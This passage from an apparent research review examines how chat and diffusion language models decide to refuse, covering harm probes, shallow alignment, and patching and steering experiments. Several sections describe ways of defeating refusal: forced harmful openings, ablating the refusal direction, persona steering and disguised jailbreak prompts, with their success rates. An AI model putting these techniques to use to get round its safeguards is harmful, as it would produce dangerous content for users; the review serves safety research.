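The probe's scores support the harm explanation less than the refusals do. Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, the probe gave harmful AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97, but harmful XSTest prompts only 0.49 and harmless ones 0.21. It separated the two XSTest groups with an AUC of 0.79, which suggests that it detects more than alarming words, since both groups contain them. But the change of source affected the scores more than the change in harm did. Harmful prompts scored 0.48 lower on XSTest than on AdvBench, while harmful and harmless prompts within XSTest differed by only 0.28, although the XSTest requests may also be less severe. When Kwon added a second source of harmful prompts to the training data, the probe caught more harmful requests but wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 12%.

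### What a convincing test needs

A stronger test would vary harm, alarming words and sentence form separately, using prompts from one source. The regression would then be

log [P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁H + b₂W + b₃F,

where F is 1 for prompts in the form typical of harmful test requests. With examples of all eight combinations, the effect of harm no longer includes the effect of form. Human readers should check that the rewritten prompts sound natural and have the intended meaning, which would avoid sentences like the one about making "a bread". Since some harmful requests have no innocent-sounding equivalent, researchers should also report which ones they left out. The model should refuse some of the harmful prompts and answer others, because a model that refuses all of them can't reveal a modest effect of wording.

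Probes need further controls. A word-count classifier trained on the same prompts shows how accurately vocabulary alone can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both the harmful and the harmless test prompts should come from sources the probe has not seen, and researchers should report AUC as well as accuracy. If they add an instruction to bring out the model's judgment, they should repeat the test with meaningless labels, as David and Fomin did.

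To show that refusal uses what such a probe detects, researchers could compute a harm direction from prompts with one vocabulary and form, then use it to steer the model on prompts with different vocabulary and form. If the direction represents harm, it should change refusals on the new prompts more than would a random direction of the same length or a direction computed from alarming words alone.

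## Why training concentrates refusal in the first tokens

Chat models mostly refuse in the first few tokens of an answer, whether they are responding to the harm in a request or only to its wording. Researchers have proposed three causes. The training examples may contain refusals only at the start of an answer, the training objective may do nothing to encourage refusal later on, or models that generate text from left to right may learn little from the later words of a refusal.

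The remedy depends on the cause. If the gap is in the training examples, developers could write new ones. If it is in the objective, they could change what they reward or where the model starts writing. If left-to-right generation is responsible, more training of the usual kind won't help.

### Examples that never change course

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern in supervised fine-tuning to the people who write the examples, since hardly anyone would naturally write an answer that begins by helping with a burglary and then refuses. The training loss has one term for each token of the example answer. When the example is a refusal, each token follows only the request and the earlier tokens of that refusal, so no term covers what the model should write after it has begun a harmful answer. Training on refusals can still change what the model writes there, but only as a side effect of updating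 weights that are shared across all positions. The missing examples explain why the model isn't directly taught to refuse late, but not why the side effect is so small.

The argument applies less well to preference fine-tuning. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and minimises

−log σ(β [log p(r | x) / p₀(r | x) − log p(h | x) / p₀(h | x)]),

where x is the request, r the preferred answer, h the rejected one, p₀ the model before this training, σ the logistic function and β a constant. If h is a harmful answer, the loss includes every token of it, so the model does receive training at late positions in harmful answers. This training makes the next harmful token less likely without showing the model what to write instead. The loss also compares whole answers, so a model can reduce much of it by changing only the first few tokens.

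### Rewards for answers the model no longer writes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. Qi and colleagues point out that if a model always opens with a refusal, it will almost never produce a harmful opening. Training therefore hardly penalizes the way it would continue such an opening.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model refuses at its first token with probability a. If it doesn't, it backs out later with probability b, and otherwise it gives a harmful answer. The probability of harm is (1 − a)(1 − b). If a and b each depend on a logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, the gradients on the two logits have sizes

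a(1 − a)(1 − b) for refusing at once, and (1 − a)b(1 − b) for backing out.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.02, the gradient is 0.245 for refusing at once and 0.0098 for backing out, so training mostly teaches the model to refuse at once. If a rises to 0.99 while b stays the same, the gradient for backing out falls to about 0.0002, and the model learns almost nothing more about how to recover from an unsafe opening.

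Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a stronger conclusion by considering how much each token can still change the outcome. Let Hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. The gradient of expected harm with respect to the model's weights is

Σ E[Cov(Hₜ, ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))],

where the sum runs over positions and the covariance is over the possible tokens yₜ at each position. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing. Young calls the point after which this always holds the harm horizon. Before that point, the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm that its token resolves.

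Young's objective also penalises divergence from the base model, so the best solution leaves positions beyond the horizon unchanged. On this account, shallow alignment is the optimum for the usual objective, so better optimisation would not remove it. The horizon may well be short in practice, since a five-word refusal opening was nearly enough to determine the outcome in Qi and colleagues' test of base models.

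The theorem's zero gradient is best read as an approximation to a small one. If the first few tokens completely determined the harm, a later refusal could not reduce it, and Young's remedy, a penalty for failing to refuse after a harmful opening, would be useless.

The main theorem about divergence also treats each position separately, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at all of them. In an appendix, Young allows for this and predicts that training will change the later positions without making refusal more likely there. An experiment by Bach and colleagues gives some evidence against this prediction. They penalised the tokens that the base model favoured, which in effect amplified the difference between the base and fine-tuned models, and this nearly eliminated harmful answers after a forced opening. If that difference had nothing to do with harm at later positions, amplifying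 it there should not have helped. But the forced opening was only four tokens long, so the improvement may have come from positions still within the horizon.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested the reward explanation by starting some chains of thought with unsafe reasoning from another model during reinforcement learning. The reward still depended only on the final response, so the model had to abandon the supplied reasoning to earn it. In a test that supplied harmful reasoning, these models scored 24% better on safety than models trained with other methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests.

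This supports Qi and colleagues' argument, because the model learned to recover once training included situations that called for it. It also fits the data explanation, since a supplied opening fills the same gap in the training data as a new kind of example.

### How much each token teaches

A model may also learn less from the later tokens of a refusal because it can already predict them. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct token's logit is

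p − 1.

Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05. The gradient on that token's logit then has size 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill", the next word is easy to predict. If the model gives it a probability of 0.98, the gradient on its logit has size 0.02, so the first token's gradient is 47.5 times as large.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* bases a general explanation on this difference. A model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for each text and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model gives each next token in the text a probability above 1 − ε. The paper assumes that base models have this property on both refusals and harmful answers. The explanation works only if t_c falls within the first few tokens, but the definition puts no limit on t_c.

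Under this assumption, small changes to the weights barely alter the model's later predictions. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, then

‖∇p‖ < C√(2ε) for every t > t_c.

Later tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The paper shows by induction that this remains true over many training steps, so the predictions for those tokens end up close to the base model's. The proof also requires limits on the second derivatives, the size of the loss gradient and the learning rate.

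Real models are far from this ideal. The researchers took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the tokens of those answers. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off around 0.5. The paper calls this a soft version of the assumption and notes that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible.

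But the bound is useless at that level, because with ε = 0.5 it becomes ‖∇p‖ < C, which is true of any prediction, however uncertain. The simpler formula also gives only a modest difference. An average probability of 0.5 means an average gradient of size 0.5, more than half of the 0.95 for the first token in the example. A refusal also has many later tokens, and their combined effect could exceed that of the first few unless their effects largely cancel out.

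The limit on the learning rate further weakens the theorem because it restricts how far the weights can move in total. If they move little enough, any smooth model's predictions will stay close to their starting values at every position, including the first. The paper proves that later predictions change little, but it assumes that training succeeds at the early ones.

Small gradients may not be needed to explain why models fail to recover once they have begun a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the later gradients come from the later words of refusals, so larger ones would mainly teach the model to finish a refusal it had begun. The model would still fail to recover because the training examples include no harmful answers. The gradient explanation matters more for DPO, where the training data do include them.

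### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

The paper's experiments give stronger evidence about how models continue text than about how they learned to do so. If models tend to continue what they have just written, a refusal at the start should not protect the rest of the answer. One experiment cut refusals off at random points, added a short passage from a harmful answer and let the model continue. In more than 75% of cases, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B did not return to refusing.

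They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways. The table gives the failure rates when the harmful passage was 25 or 100 tokens long.

| Further training | Passage at the start, 25 tokens | Passage at the start, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
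| Refusals after a harmful passage placed inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

With ordinary training, the harmful passage had almost the same effect in both places. The most recent text therefore seems to matter more than the first words of the answer, which counts against the idea that opening with a refusal makes the rest of the answer safe. However, the scoring was crude. The researchers counted a failure whenever the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so a model that switched to a harmless subject without using one would also have failed.

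The other two rows show that training can weaken this tendency in a left-to-right model. They don't identify its cause, because this training both adds the missing examples and produces large gradients at later positions. A refusal is unlikely after harmful text, so p is low and the gradient is close to its maximum size.

### Distance or confidence

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the 2026 conference version of their paper, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also blame small gradients at later positions, but explain them differently. They argue that later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which dilutes the training signal as it passes through attention. They also argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a later token contributes mainly to its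 own term.

Neither reason fits transformers very well. Every position passes through the same number of layers, and attention connects distant tokens directly, so the path between tokens does not lengthen with distance as it does in a recurrent network. Attention might still spread its weight more thinly over a long text. Transformers also have no separate parameters for early positions. The activations at those positions do receive gradients from later losses, but those gradients help the model predict the later tokens.

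The two explanations make different predictions about an unexpected word late in an answer. The word should produce a large gradient if gradient size depends on confidence, but a small one if it depends on distance. Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position, but neither they nor *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* presents measurements of it.

Qi and colleagues measured the loss and gradient at each token position while fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers, the reverse of refusal training. Both were much larger at the first few positions. The confidence explanation predicts this, because a chat model assigns a low probability to a harmful opening but a much higher one to a harmful continuation once that opening is in place. An explanation based on distance from the start would predict the same pattern, so the measurement doesn't show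 which explanation is right.

Bach and colleagues' remedy gives the model a training signal throughout harmful answers. It penalises tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does, and trains the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the chat model. After forced openings, the harmful-answer rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. In 384 tests, Qwen3 gave 196 safe answers that reasoned explicitly about safety, up from 9.

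The method as described does not use newly written refusals that come late in a response. Its success suggests that the chat models already had some tendency to behave safely at later positions, but that the original training had left it too weak. This fits the description of safety learning as incomplete, whether the cause was distance or confidence.

### Diffusion models as a test

A diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks. At each denoising step, it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some predictions, and leaves the other positions blank for the next step. A word near the end can therefore appear before a word at the beginning, so researchers can distinguish tokens that are generated early from tokens that come early in the text.

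Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Beyond Token Positions*. When the chat versions refused, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading predictions within the first 8% of the steps and the first 2% to 8% of the positions. To separate the effect of step from that of position, they placed a refusing or complying sentence in the blank answer before the first step and varied its position. The table gives the rates of harmful answers.

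| Model | Sentence | None | At the start | A quarter of the way in | Three quarters of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA chat | Complying | 1.29% | 93.93% | 51.12% | 29.71% |
| Dream chat | Complying | 1.92% | 74.12% | 20.45% | 5.11% |
| LLaDA base | Refusing | 86.26% | 7.67% | 35.14% | 41.85% |
| Dream base | Refusing | 66.45% | 10.86% | 35.78% | 60.38% |

A sentence present from the first step affected the outcome even when it appeared late in the answer. Wang and colleagues call this shallow-step alignment. But the sentence's position also made a large difference, especially in Dream, where a late sentence had little effect. Part of the difference may arise because a complying sentence at the start leaves almost the whole answer for harmful instructions.

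Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, forced LLaDA's first word to be "Sorry" at different steps during generation. Doing so earlier reduced harmful answers more, so timing matters even when position is fixed.

However, early predictions don't always determine the final answer. Among LLaDA's unsafe answers in Wang and colleagues' study, 98% had a refusing word as the top prediction at some point in the first 16 positions, but the model kept such a word in only 4.1%. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) describes the opposite change, in which permissive fragments appear early and later steps often correct them.

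In another experiment on LLaDA, Xie, Song and Luo (*Where to Start Alignment?*, 2025) found that phrases forced into the model's answers did more harm in the middle than at the start, which seems to contradict the effect of position. But the phrases at the start expressed general agreement, while those in the middle introduced the next step of a procedure, implying that the instructions were already under way. This difference in wording may account for the result. Wang and colleagues' experiment is the better test of position because they used the same sentence at every position.

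Xie and colleagues also found that LLaDA fills in its answers almost from left to right in practice, for both harmless and harmful requests. Early steps and early positions therefore largely coincide when nobody intervenes, so the place where refusals normally appear is weak evidence of which of the two matters, and the interventions are more informative.

These findings suggest that shallow alignment does not require left-to-right generation. The confidence explanation can still hold in a broader form, because a diffusion model also fits new words to those it has already kept. A blank in a nearly complete refusal is easy to fill, but when the whole answer is blank, the model must first determine whether to refuse. Training would then teach it most about refusal at the earliest generation steps, regardless of where in the answer those steps place words.

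The remaining effect of position is easier to explain by the training data. On one set of harmful requests, 97.44% of LLaDA's safe answers followed a stock pattern that often began with an apology, so the model had probably learned where refusals usually appear as well as how they are worded. Wang and colleagues did not study how training produced this behaviour. To test the explanation, researchers could train two copies of a diffusion model on the same refusals, with the refusing sentence first in one set and last in the other, and check whether the sensitive position moves with that sentence.

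## What the refusal decision reads

A chat model usually decides whether to refuse at the start of its answer, so the decision must depend on what the model has extracted from the request by then. Probes can often find information about harm at that point, but only an intervention can show whether refusal depends on it. Reblitz-Richardson ran the most detailed test of this kind, mainly on OLMo 3. Other researchers have traced which parts of a model turn information about the request into a refusal.

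### The channel before the answer

Reblitz-Richardson's finding that activations vary along few dimensions at the final template token rests on a measure called the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, computed over many texts, then

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Four axes with a variance of 4 each give a ratio of 16² / 64 = 4. If one axis has a variance of 13 and the other three have 1 each, the total is still 16, but the ratio falls to 256 / 172 ≈ 1.5 because the activations vary mostly along one axis.

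At the final template token, the ratio was 14.7 in OLMo 3, 12.8 in GPT-OSS, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 and 8.6 in Qwen2.5, out of several thousand dimensions. The ratio for ordinary text depends on how one samples the text. Llama's was 97.3 at the last word of each text but 26.7 when Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all the words.

Some narrowing is expected because the template token is the same in every conversation, while the words of a text vary. A low ratio also doesn't limit what refusal can depend on, because the ratio measures variance rather than information. OLMo's activations vary less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of comparable random directions, so the refusal signal hardly affects the ratio.

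The same token also holds a direction for moral judgment, which Reblitz-Richardson computed from activations just before the model approved or disapproved of something. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama. Random pairs of directions in such a narrow space are often more similar than that, and 5% of them exceed 0.41 in OLMo. Qwen's similarity of 0.32 was also below its corresponding 5% threshold of 0.42, though not by much. Refusing a request and judging it wrong therefore seem to be different outputs, but they could still depend on the same information about the request.

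### Exchanging the content of matched requests

Reblitz-Richardson tested this by patching between the requests in similarly worded pairs, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one user might ask for help embezzling money from an employer, and the other for help handling the employer's money honestly. The test measures how far the patch moves the activation at the final template token along the refusal and judgment directions.

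The patch can also be restricted to part of the information. Reblitz-Richardson compared morally loaded text with neutral text, such as a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist and one who only slows down, and ranked the directions in which the two kinds differ. These directions span what the paper calls the moral subspace. If x is the original activation and y the one from the matched request, a restricted patch gives

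x′ = x + P(y − x),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The transfer is the effect of this patch divided by the effect of copying everything. The table gives the results for OLMo 3.

| Number of moral directions patched | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

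Adding moral content kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. A single harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, and random directions gave almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm and only slightly on the model's other moral information.

The evidence that harm influences refusal is stronger than the evidence that it is the main influence. With a transfer of 0.33, the harm direction leaves two thirds of the effect unexplained, and about 76% of the effect lies outside all 16 moral directions. The unexplained part could come from aspects of harm that the harm direction misses. It could also come from wording, since a request to embezzle money contains an alarming word that its harmless counterpart lacks.

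The contrast between refusal and judgment is also uncertain. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, 23 from the first run and 19 from a replication, and the judgment figures come from a subset of those pairs. The estimated difference in transfer was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling whether the difference is real would take about 140 pairs. The case for a difference rests instead on the refusal curve, which levelled off in both sets of pairs, although the replication was inconclusive by itself.

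OLMo is not well suited to this test because it seldom refuses requests of this type. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the same task at five levels of severity, from planning a household budget to laundering the proceeds of a crime, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful versions. The patching results therefore describe an internal signal, and we don't know how often the same patches would change OLMo's actual answer.

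A separate experiment that did examine answers suggests that refusal and judgment are less independent than the patching results imply. Removing the judgment direction from OLMo's activations raised the number of refusals on 100 harmful requests from 62 to 74. All 12 changes were from complying to refusing, and removing any of five random directions changed nothing. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgment affects refusal or the edit disturbed something close to the refusal mechanism.

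### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Not all of the other models show the same pattern as OLMo. The table gives the transfer from the moral subspace and, where Reblitz-Richardson reports it, from the harm direction.

| Model and layer | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment | Harm direction alone, to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
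| Llama 3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5, layer 14 | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral subspace affected refusal as much as it affected judgment, and its effect on refusal was considerably larger than the harm direction's. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral information in general. Depth explains some of the contrast with OLMo, because the gap between refusal and judgment in OLMo was only 0.10 at layer 12. But Llama's refusal transfer at that layer was about twice OLMo's.

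An edit to the weights supports this reading of Llama. Removing the refusal direction cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 47.5% and its accuracy on moral judgment questions from 75% to 60.4%. Comparable random edits left accuracy at about 75%. In OLMo and Qwen, the same kind of edit eliminated refusals but changed moral judgment no more than random edits did.

Llama's refusal decision also appears to occur earlier. Replacing harmful content with harmless content lowered the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16. Adding harmful content at layer 16 still raised the signal.

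The result for Qwen is unresolved. The model's refusals depend on more than the single harm direction, but with 19 pairs, the difference between refusal and judgment could be zero.

For GPT-OSS there is only a similarity between directions, with no patching result. During the model's reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson also gave the model reasoning for either refusing or complying. The model refused all seven harmless requests when the reasoning described them as dangerous. It complied with six of ten harmful requests when the reasoning described them as innocent, and with five when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test.

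So the reasoning after the prompt can still change GPT-OSS's decision. But the samples are very small, and the experimenter wrote the reasoning. A model that tends to continue whatever text it is given would behave in much the same way, so the test doesn't show how often GPT-OSS's own reasoning changes its decision.

### From the request to the refusing words

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared what attention and the small network that follows it in each layer, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), contribute in the base and chat versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained probes to detect harm in the output of each, and they measured support for refusal with the score

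E = log Σ exp(zᵣ) − log Σ exp(z_c).

Here z is the score a token would get if the model converted its current activations into words straight away, r runs over words typical of refusals, and c runs over words typical of compliance. A component contributes to refusal if adding its output raises E, and raises it more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

In all 36 models, harm was easier to detect in the output of attention than in the output of the MLPs, especially in early layers. In every chat model, however, the MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did. Their contribution was larger in the chat version than in the base version of all 18 pairs, and the median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% in the base models to 64% in the chat models. Harm was no easier to detect after post-training, which seems to have taught these models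 to act on information they already had.

Part of this division arises because only attention can carry information from the request to the final token in a transformer. The score E also depends on particular words, which usually become readable only in late layers. Earlier layers could therefore determine the refusal in a form that E doesn't detect.

Weng and colleagues then copied attention outputs from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one, which made some models refuse harmless requests. They checked whether restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers would undo this effect. The table shows the number of refusals out of 100 harmless requests with reasoning switched off.

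| Model | No change | Attention patched | Attention patched, later MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the four models, information carried by attention caused refusals, and much of its effect passed through later MLPs. This is more direct evidence than Reblitz-Richardson's that information about a request changes what the model does. It identifies that information less precisely, because the copied outputs carried every difference between the two requests. It also doesn't pinpoint which later MLPs carry the effect. In Gemma, restoring the selected MLPs blocked 82% of the effect on E, but restoring a random set of later ones blocked 74%.

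In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that start the refusal process, using political censorship and harmful requests as test cases. A head in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B attended to the sensitive word in a political prompt, and to punctuation in a harmless prompt with the same syntax. Later heads that strengthened the refusal signal attended mostly to formatting and position tokens. Disabling the layer-17 head weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

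This arrangement could explain why refusal depends so heavily on the chat template even though the content of the request determines it. One component would take information from the sensitive words, and later components would pick up the result at the template tokens. However, replacing this head's output alone with the one from the harmless prompt removed only 1.13% of the measured difference between the two prompts. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the corresponding head left all 30 test refusals in place, and disabling 26 heads together still left 18.

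Other searches for a compact refusal mechanism have also found that the mechanism is widely distributed. In OLMo, the strongest attention head supplied 11.7% of the refusal-specific signal from attention, and 67 heads were needed to reach 80%. None of the ten strongest heads specialised in harm. Kwon found that a probe using all of a small Qwen model's activations predicted its refusals better than any single direction did, although in SmolLM2 one direction was enough.

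### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline harmless requests that are impossible to answer, which provides another test of what the refusal signal represents. If the signal represents harm, it should be absent when a model declines only because it doesn't know the answer.

For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. One prompt in each set asks for something unknowable, such as information about an invented person, and another asks for something unsafe. The other two are slightly altered versions of these that the model should answer. Subtracting each answerable version from its counterpart gives one direction for ignorance and one for safety.

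At the final prompt token, the directions for safety refusals and refusals from ignorance had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, across six models. A probe trained on safety refusals also identified refusals from ignorance with 80–86% accuracy, while a probe trained on refusals from ignorance identified safety refusals with 58–63% accuracy. The directions separated clearly only in the last layers, where one favoured words about availability and the other favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model first determines that it will refuse and then determines the grounds.

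If a direction represented only harm, it would not also appear when the model refuses because it doesn't know the answer. The shared part could represent a general decision to decline, or just preparation to output a word like "sorry". Harm could still play a part earlier, since safety and ignorance could be separate causes of the same decision.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests that assume the model has a body. They computed a direction for each kind from the model's activations just before the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, so Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction doesn't describe all refusals.

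Yet steering with any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, even when the direction came from requests that were merely incomplete. Differences between directions would be hard to see under such strong steering, but Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off between the two rates at lower strengths.

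The direction did change how the model refused. Directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while those from safety datasets produced remarks about harm and the law. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that, in the same model, disabling a set of safety-related features in a late layer changed some refusals from "I cannot" to warnings that the request was dangerous. So when a refusal mentions harm, the remark may reflect a late choice of wording and not the reason the model refused.

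Joad and colleagues also found that removing a direction computed from a single kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test, while removing one computed from all 11 kinds reversed 81%. The kinds therefore share a component, which a direction computed from only one kind captures poorly.

### Persona and the last layers

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) argues that a fully formed refusal signal may not lead to a refusal. Zhong and Li computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing the model's activations when it was told to be compliant and when it was told to be the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. The direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so it did not simply cancel the refusal signal.

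Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 restored almost no refusals, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the refusal rate to 65.5%. Zhong and Li infer that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed.

The researchers steered the model by adding the persona direction at layer 20. Removing it at layer 22, after two more layers had processed it, restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there restored none. This is a better test than removing the persona direction at layer 20, which gave a stronger result (96.8%) but proves little because it mostly undid the steering before any later layer could use it.

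The steering also damaged the answers. Only 42% of Llama's responses were classed as complying, and 56% were degenerate. Steering reduced refusals less in Qwen2.5-7B, from 69.0% to 31.9%. The experiment shows that a strong disturbance in the late layers can prevent refusal, but not that a model's ordinary persona controls whether it refuses.

### How well a positional gate that reads harm fits

Both explanations would be partly right if a model decided whether to refuse at a fixed token position, just before its answer, based on how harmful the request seems.

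The evidence that models decide whether to refuse at a particular token position is fairly good. In six reasoning models, Weng and colleagues could detect harm throughout the chain of thought, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal until the visible answer began. The score for that contribution depends on refusing words, which would seldom come next in the middle of a chain of thought, so the difference between the two stages is probably exaggerated. Llama's early commitment is compatible with a fixed position, since a model can decide in its middle layers while processing the last token before the answer. GPT-OSS fits this account only if the decision comes after the reasoning.

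The idea that the gate responds specifically to harm has less support. The evidence for it is strongest in OLMo, but even there the harm direction explains only a third of the effect. Llama uses broader moral information, and the findings on ignorance and incomplete requests suggest that much of the mechanism is shared by refusals of every kind. These results fit better with a general refusal gate that has harm as one of its inputs.

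It remains unclear how separate the model's representation of harm is from its decision to refuse. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares requests made in conversation with requests carried out through software tools. It reports that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned wherever both could be estimated, with a cosine similarity of 76–97% of its ceiling. Most of the models refused too many of the harmful requests to allow a reliable estimate of the refusal direction. The same overlap between harm and refusal makes the two hard to separate in other studies.

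## Whether the model still recognises harm once it has begun to answer

When a chat model continues a harmful answer after a forced opening, either its activations no longer represent the harm, or they still do but this no longer leads to refusal. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because training a model to act on its representation of harm is of little use if that representation is gone.

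Kwon points out that a forced opening comes after the request, so it leaves the harm signal in the request's activations unchanged. Researchers disagree only about whether that signal reaches the answer's tokens.

### A probe that fails after the opening words

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, argue that the harm signal fades as soon as a model begins to comply. They trained a linear probe to distinguish 100 harmful requests from 100 safe ones, using Llama-2-7B-Chat's final-layer activations at the end of each request, where it was more than 98% accurate. They then forced the model to begin its answer with a short agreeing phrase and applied the same probe to the tokens that followed. The probe's accuracy fell quickly towards 50%, which is chance, and stayed only slightly above that for the rest of the answer. In a two-dimensional projection, the harmful and safe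 requests formed separate clusters before the agreeing phrase and a single cluster after it.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the style of compliance overwrites the model's record of what the user wants. But they looked only at the final layer, whose activations determine the next token. After the same agreeing phrase, requests about a bomb and a cake may lead to much the same next word, in which case their final activations would converge even if earlier layers still separated them. The projection is also weak evidence because it keeps only two of several thousand dimensions, and harmful and harmless requests could differ along any of the others.

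Zhou and colleagues' own remedy depends on the user's intent remaining in the activations after a forced opening. They trained a second probe, a small neural network, to give the same output for a request whether it stood alone or was followed by an agreeing opening or part of a harmful answer. Their paper includes a theorem that such a probe can recover the user's intent if each activation is a suitable mixture of intent and style, but no probe could do so if the opening had erased the intent. They then used this probe's output as a penalty in further training, and the success rate of forced openings against Llama 2 fell from 27.1% to zero, which suggests that the probe had found a usable signal.

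### Harm directions computed from the answer

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed four directions, two from the prompt and two from the answer. Like earlier researchers, they took a harm direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the template token after it. For the other two, they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. If H is the mean for harmful answers, B the mean for harmless answers and R the mean for refusals, then, before scaling to length 1,

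harm direction in the answer = H − B,

refusal direction in the answer = R − H.

The models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers obtained harmful answers by removing the refusal direction found in the prompt.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the four directions overlap considerably at layer 12. By layer 27, the two harm directions are still similar to each other, as are the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal have mostly separated. For example, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions from the answer falls from 0.45 to 0.27. So late in the network, a model's activations could represent harm strongly without moving far towards refusal.

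Qwen2.5-7B fits this description less well. In its answers, the similarity between the representations of harm and refusal rose from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27. This is hard to reconcile with Chua and colleagues' report that the two separate in the answers of all five model families they tested.

They then measured the signals during three kinds of successful attack. When the prompt asked the model to adopt a persona, Llama's harm signal at the request was high and its refusal signal low. When another model reworded the request, the harm signal fell below that of harmless requests, while the refusal signal rose. Both signals were low for requests disguised as code, so the model seemed to mistake these requests for harmless ones.

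Once the model had begun to answer, the harm signal was strong for the first two kinds of attack. It was moderate for the code attack, weaker than for other harmful answers but distinct from the signal for harmless ones. According to Chua and colleagues, the model recognises harm while writing it, even when it missed the harm in the request. They use this finding to design a training method that ties the two signals together.

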